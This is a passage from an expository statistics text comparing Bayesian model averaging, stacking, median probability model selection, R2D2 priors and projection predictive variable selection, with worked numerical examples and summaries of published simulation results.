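$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sum_k w_k\,p(x_i\mid x_{-i},M_k), \qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

3. Combine the models' forecasts from the full data using these weights.

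Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the only two candidate models assign heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7. Neither model has a parameter to estimate, so leaving out a toss does not change its forecast. If stacking gives the second model weight w, the combined forecast is 0.4 + 0.3w. The score is highest when this forecast equals the observed proportion of heads, or the nearest value between 0.4 and 0.7. The table shows the results of model averaging and stacking when exactly 60% of the tosses are heads and the prior odds are even.

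| Tosses | Averaging: weight on 0.7 | Averaging: forecast | Stacking: weight on 0.7 | Stacking: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.593 | 0.67 | 0.600 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.685 | 0.67 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.699 | 0.67 | 0.600 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.67 | 0.600 |

Averaging eventually puts almost all its weight on the 0.7 model because that model is closer to the truth, with a KL divergence of 0.023 compared with 0.081 for the other model. Stacking keeps both models and gives the 0.7 model a weight of two thirds. This weight is not the probability that the coin's bias is 0.7, since both models are false.

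Real samples rarely contain exactly 60% heads, which makes stacking less accurate when the sample is small. With 10 tosses, the expected excess loss per forecast is 0.026 for stacking and 0.018 for averaging. With 100 tosses, it is about 0.005 for stacking and 0.025 for averaging. Estimating the bias directly from 100 tosses also gives an excess loss of about 0.005, so stacking these two models is no better than fitting one model that includes both.

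### How stacking did in tests

Yao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates had the correct standard deviation and integer means from 1 to 8. Averaging converged to the model with mean 3. Stacking had a better log score except in extremely small samples, although no mixture of the candidates can reproduce the true distribution exactly.

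They then kept the sample at 15 observations and added more copies of the model with mean 4. Each copy received its own share of the prior probability, so the averaged forecast moved towards 4 and got worse. Stacking was unaffected, because a duplicate adds no new forecast to combine. This matters when an analyst's list of models contains many slight variations of one idea.

In a regression with 15 weak predictors, each candidate model used only one of them. Stacking beat averaging and every kind of model selection at sample sizes from 5 to 200. Averaging beat selection in small samples, but lost that advantage as the sample grew and its weight moved to a single model.

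In a second version, the first candidate model used one predictor, and each later candidate added the next, up to all 15, so the largest model was true. Most methods gave it nearly all the weight in large samples, but averaging and selection by marginal likelihood did not. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the coefficients. With fixed priors, the marginal likelihood should eventually be highest for the full model, so this looks like another case of wide priors delaying the switch to the larger model.

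Stacking was unstable in the smallest samples of this version. Its weights depend on the LOO scores, which were poor estimates of performance on new data when there were fewer than five observations per parameter.

They also applied stacking to a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells contained unsafe levels of arsenic. Eight models predicted which households would switch to another well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a model with flexible curves for distance and arsenic level, but it gave a weight of 0.09 to a plain logistic regression, even though the flexible model includes it as a special case. The flexible model's distance curve behaved oddly at very short distances, and mixing in the plain model reduced this problem slightly.

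Despite these results, Yao and colleagues prefer, when possible, to build one larger model that includes the candidates. Stacking fits each model separately, so the models cannot share information.

### The best single model may not be the most probable

Sometimes outside constraints require one model for all future forecasts. Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, showed that if the loss is squared error, a Bayesian should use the model whose forecasts are closest to the Bayesian average. This is often not the most probable model.

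Let $p_i$ be the *inclusion probability* of variable i, the total posterior probability of all the models that contain it. The *median probability model* consists of the variables with $p_i$ of at least one half. Barbieri and Berger prove that it is the best single model under these conditions:

- The candidates are linear regressions with normal noise.
- The explanatory variables are uncorrelated, both in the data and in the cases to forecast.
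- The posterior mean of each coefficient is the same in every model that contains it. Flat priors and independent normal priors both give this.
- The list contains every subset of the variables, or is a nested sequence. Some other structured lists also qualify.

For nested models, the variables can be correlated as long as future cases resemble the data and every model shrinks its least-squares estimates by the same factor.

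The proof is short. Let $b_i$ be the posterior mean of coefficient i when variable i is in the model, and let $q_i$ be the average square of that variable. The Bayesian average uses the coefficient $p_ib_i$, while a single model uses either $b_i$ or zero. The expected extra loss of the single model is therefore

$$\sum_i q_i\,b_i^2\,(l_i-p_i)^2,$$

where $l_i$ is 1 if the model contains variable i and 0 otherwise. Each term is smallest when $p_i$ is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1.

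Suppose there are three uncorrelated variables and the noise variance is known. The analyst thinks it quite likely that none of them matters, so the empty model gets prior probability 9/16 and each of the other seven gets 1/16. The Bayes factor for including each variable is 2, and with independent normal priors these factors multiply. In the last column, $q_ib_i^2$ is 1 for every variable.

| Variables in the model | Number of such models | Posterior probability of each | Expected extra loss |
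|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9/35 = 0.26 | 0.79 |
| One | 3 | 2/35 = 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Two | 3 | 4/35 = 0.11 | 0.74 |
| All three | 1 | 8/35 = 0.23 | 0.71 |

The empty model is the most probable of the eight, but it also has the highest expected loss. Each variable has an inclusion probability of 18/35, or about 0.51, so the median probability model contains all three. That inclusion probability is the sum of the probabilities of the four models that contain the variable, each of which is less probable than the empty model.

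The example depends on its unusual prior. The two models coincide if the prior treats the inclusion of each variable as independent of the others, the noise variance is known, and the coefficients have independent normal priors. They also coincide whenever one model has more than half the posterior probability.

Barbieri and Berger tested the rule on a curve that no finite polynomial matches, which Shibata had used to show AIC predicting better than BIC. Across three sample sizes with three priors each, the median probability model did better than the most probable one in eight of the nine settings and tied in the other. In one setting with 100 observations, its loss was 0.43, against 0.47 for the most probable model, 0.44 for averaging, and 0.59 for both AIC and BIC. Part of its advantage over AIC and BIC came from better coefficient estimates, since the models those criteria selected were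 fitted by plain least squares.

They concluded that people had misread Shibata's result as showing that Bayesian model choice fails when no candidate model is true. BIC at best approximates choosing the most probable model, and a Bayesian who wants forecasts should often choose a different one.

The rule can fail when variables are correlated. Suppose a data set contains the same measurement twice. The posterior probability is 0.2 that the model contains only the first copy, 0.2 that it contains only the second, and 0.2 that it contains both. Each copy then has an inclusion probability of 0.4, so the median probability model drops both, although the probability that at least one belongs is 0.6. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2018) shows that under a suitable prior the best model in such a case keeps at least one copy, and any one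 copy is enough. It also reports that correlation usually harms the median probability model only slightly, and less than it harms the most probable model.

### Using only the largest model

In *To select or not to select*, Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) ask whether analysts need to select or combine models if the largest one has a good prior. They began with two regressions, one with no explanatory variable and one with a variable x. The true effect of x ranged from 0.01 to 1, with a noise variance of 1. They simulated 500 data sets for each effect, with 20 or 100 observations, and tested the forecasts on 2,000 new observations.

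They compared five ways of forecasting:

- always use the larger model
- use the larger model only if its Bayes factor is above 6
- use the model with the better LOO score
- average the models by posterior probability
- stack them

The small model forecast best when the effect was close to zero. With 100 observations, the larger model forecast better by more than 4 log units when the effect exceeded about 0.3. The normal-mean formulas used earlier give the same point, since (100 × 0.3² − 1)/2 = 4. Averaging was slightly better than either model over a narrow range of small effects. But selection, averaging and stacking all lost accuracy at effects just large enough for the small model to forecast badly, because they still gave it too much influence. The Bayes factor rule was especially prone to large losses there, and its cut-off of 6 is equivalent to a prior probability of 0.86 that the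 effect is zero.

Most of these losses were below 4 log units, so the choice of method mattered little with a single variable. The larger model stayed closest to the best forecast over the whole range.

### Priors that stay sensible as a model grows

A large model can still forecast badly if its prior was chosen one coefficient at a time. Suppose every variable has variance 1 and every coefficient has an independent normal prior with standard deviation 1. With 5 variables, the explained part of the outcome has a prior variance of 5. If the noise variance is 1, the prior implies that the variables explain about 83% of the variation. With 30 variables this becomes 97%, which few researchers would believe about their own data.

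Riha and colleagues call a prior *predictively consistent* if this does not happen. Let $\eta_d$ be the explained part of a model with d components, which in a regression is $x_1\beta_1+\dots+x_d\beta_d$. They require that, under the prior,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\eta_d)\le C \ \text{ for every } d, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\eta_d)\to L \ \text{ as } d\to\infty,$$

for some finite C and L. With the independent priors above, Var($\eta_d$) equals d, so no such C exists.

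Riha and colleagues' main example is the *R2D2 prior*. The analyst first chooses a prior for R², the share of the variance that all the variables explain together, and then divides the explained variance randomly among the coefficients. They used a prior for R² with mean 1/3. Under this prior, the explained variance equals the noise variance on average, whether there are 5 variables or 500.

They compared the two priors in several experiments:

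- **Adding variables:** With 100 observations and 30 correlated variables that all mattered and explained half the variation, forecasts under the R2D2 prior did not get worse as the model grew to its full size. Under independent priors they did. When the variables were uncorrelated and the signal was at least this strong, the two priors performed similarly. Logistic regression gave results much like those for correlated variables.
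- **Searching for variables:** Only 15 of 50 variables mattered, and a search added them one at a time by LOO score. Under independent priors, stopping early sometimes avoided worse forecasts. From about five variables onwards the R2D2 prior always forecast better, and the analyst could safely keep all 50.
- **Fitting a curve:** With 50 observations and x between −3 and 3, polynomials of high degree forecast badly. A standard normal coefficient on x¹⁹ can move the curve by about a billion at the ends of the range. Penalised splines and a Gaussian process, whose priors limit the whole curve, stayed stable as they became more complex.

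From these results, they argue that when selecting a smaller model improves forecasts, the problem may be the larger model's prior. A prior that allows wildly implausible outcomes makes the larger model overfit, and selection hides the problem without fixing it. They recommend checking for this by simulating data from the prior.

### How far that claim goes

Dropping a useless variable helps slightly even under a reasonable prior. A gain of half a log unit from dropping one is therefore no sign of a bad prior, but a gain of 20 units from dropping a few is a good reason to re-examine the prior.

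The experiments are also limited in scope. Riha and colleagues studied additive models with at least as many observations as variables, and they expect independent priors to do much worse when the variables outnumber the observations. The independent prior they usually used for comparison gave every coefficient a standard deviation of 1, however many coefficients there were. Narrower independent priors would also limit the explained variance, but they would shrink every coefficient strongly. They compared averaging and stacking with the full model only in the example with one variable, so the larger experiments do not show that a single large model beats a well-made combination of models.

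Good forecasts do not guarantee a good estimate of one particular effect. Riha and colleagues simulated trials with 150 people, half of them treated on average, and included 100 other variables in the model alongside the treatment. When the treatment shared an R2D2 prior with those variables, it received on average only 1/101 of the explained variance, and the model shrank its estimated effect to roughly 16% of its size. In the case with a weak signal and a small treatment share, the 90% intervals contained the true effect only 12% of the time. With a separate prior for the treatment, they contained it 90% of the time and were slightly narrower than those from a model with no other variables.

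The larger model also gives no probability that an effect is exactly zero, so a pharmacologist who wants to know whether a drug has any effect still has to compare models.

### A small model that imitates a large one

A hospital may want to predict recovery from 4 measurements instead of 50 because each one costs money. *Projection predictive selection* starts from the large model and looks for a small one that makes nearly the same forecasts. Catalina and Bürkner (2020), who extended it to multilevel and additive models in *Projection Predictive Inference for Generalized Linear and Additive Multilevel Models*, stress that it separates estimating the model from deciding which variables to keep. A typical search goes as follows:

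1. Fit a *reference model* with all the variables and a good prior, and check it.
2. Take a set of parameter values drawn from its posterior. For a given subset of variables, find the parameter values that bring the small model's forecasts as close as possible to those of the draw, measured by KL divergence. *Bayesian projection approaches to variable selection and exploring model uncertainty* (2009) repeats this for every draw, which gives a whole distribution of projected parameters.
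3. Add the variable that brings the small model closest to the reference model, and repeat.
4. Stop when the small model's estimated performance on new data is close enough to that of the reference model.

In linear regression, step 2 means fitting the small model by least squares to the large model's predictions instead of to the observed outcomes. Those predictions contain much less noise, so a useless variable is less likely to look useful by chance. In *Advances in projection predictive inference*, McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023) describe the method as less prone to overfitting than selecting directly by cross-validation or an information criterion. In the search experiment by Riha and colleagues, the method found small models with excellent forecasts. However, it can only be as good as its reference model, and a poor prior in that model makes the whole search unreliable.

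The selected variables may not be the ones that affect the outcome. Suppose Y is X₁ + X₂ plus noise with variance 4, where X₁ and X₂ are independent with variance 1. A third variable, X₃, is X₁ + X₂ measured with an error of variance 0.1. Once X₁ and X₂ are known, X₃ adds nothing to a forecast of Y. But the expected squared error of a model with X₃ alone is only 0.095 higher than that of a model with both real causes, or 2.4% of the unavoidable error. With X₁ alone, the expected squared error is 1 higher than with both causes. The search therefore picks X₃ first and will probably stop there.

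This is a good result for the hospital, because one measurement predicts recovery almost as well as two. But a researcher who reported that X₃ affects recovery and the others don't would be wrong about all three variables.
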